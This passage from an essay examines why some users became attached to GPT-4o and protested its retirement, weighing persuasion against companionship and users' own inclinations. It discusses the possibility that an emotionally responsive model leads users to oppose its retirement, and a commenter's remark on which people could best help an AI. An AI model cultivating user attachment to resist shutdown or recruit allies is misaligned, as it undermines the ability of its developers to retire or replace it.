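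It isn't clear that persuasion caused any of these attachments. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) discusses one researcher's warning that a model trained to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. That could happen without the model mentioning its retirement. Lai and Wu studied public posts rather than private conversations, so their results can't show whether GPT-4o encouraged anyone to defend it.

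Companionship is a better explanation for many of the protesters. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 users of the companion app Replika, which found that relationships generally developed gradually as people kept talking to it. In Wu's own data, 63 percent of the posts that mentioned personal support or a shared history also mentioned trust or a relationship. People become attached to colleagues and neighbours in much the same way. These attachments form without a sales pitch, although a company that trains its model to keep subscribers might encourage them unintentionally.

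But most people who used GPT-4o didn't join a campaign to save it, so differences between users must also matter. OpenAI reported that by January 2026 only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. This figure probably understates its appeal, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. Many of Cheng's fellow users had designed their companions' personalities, which suggests that they wanted a relationship before the AI said anything. To separate the effects of companionship from those of users' existing inclinations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a warm or a neutral assistant for several months and then withdraw it.

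If attachment depends heavily on a person's own inclination, an AI may not be able to choose who becomes attached to it. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* had the impression that people in love with an AI were mostly older and about four fifths women, and that the engineers and security experts who could help it most seemed resistant.

Still, 0.1 percent of 100 million users is 100,000 people, and some of them may have important jobs. The GPT-4o protesters mostly did things that took little effort, such as writing posts, signing petitions and complaining to OpenAI, usually in the open. People grieve for many things they wouldn't commit a crime for, so grieving for a chatbot doesn't mean someone would break the law for it, though they might.
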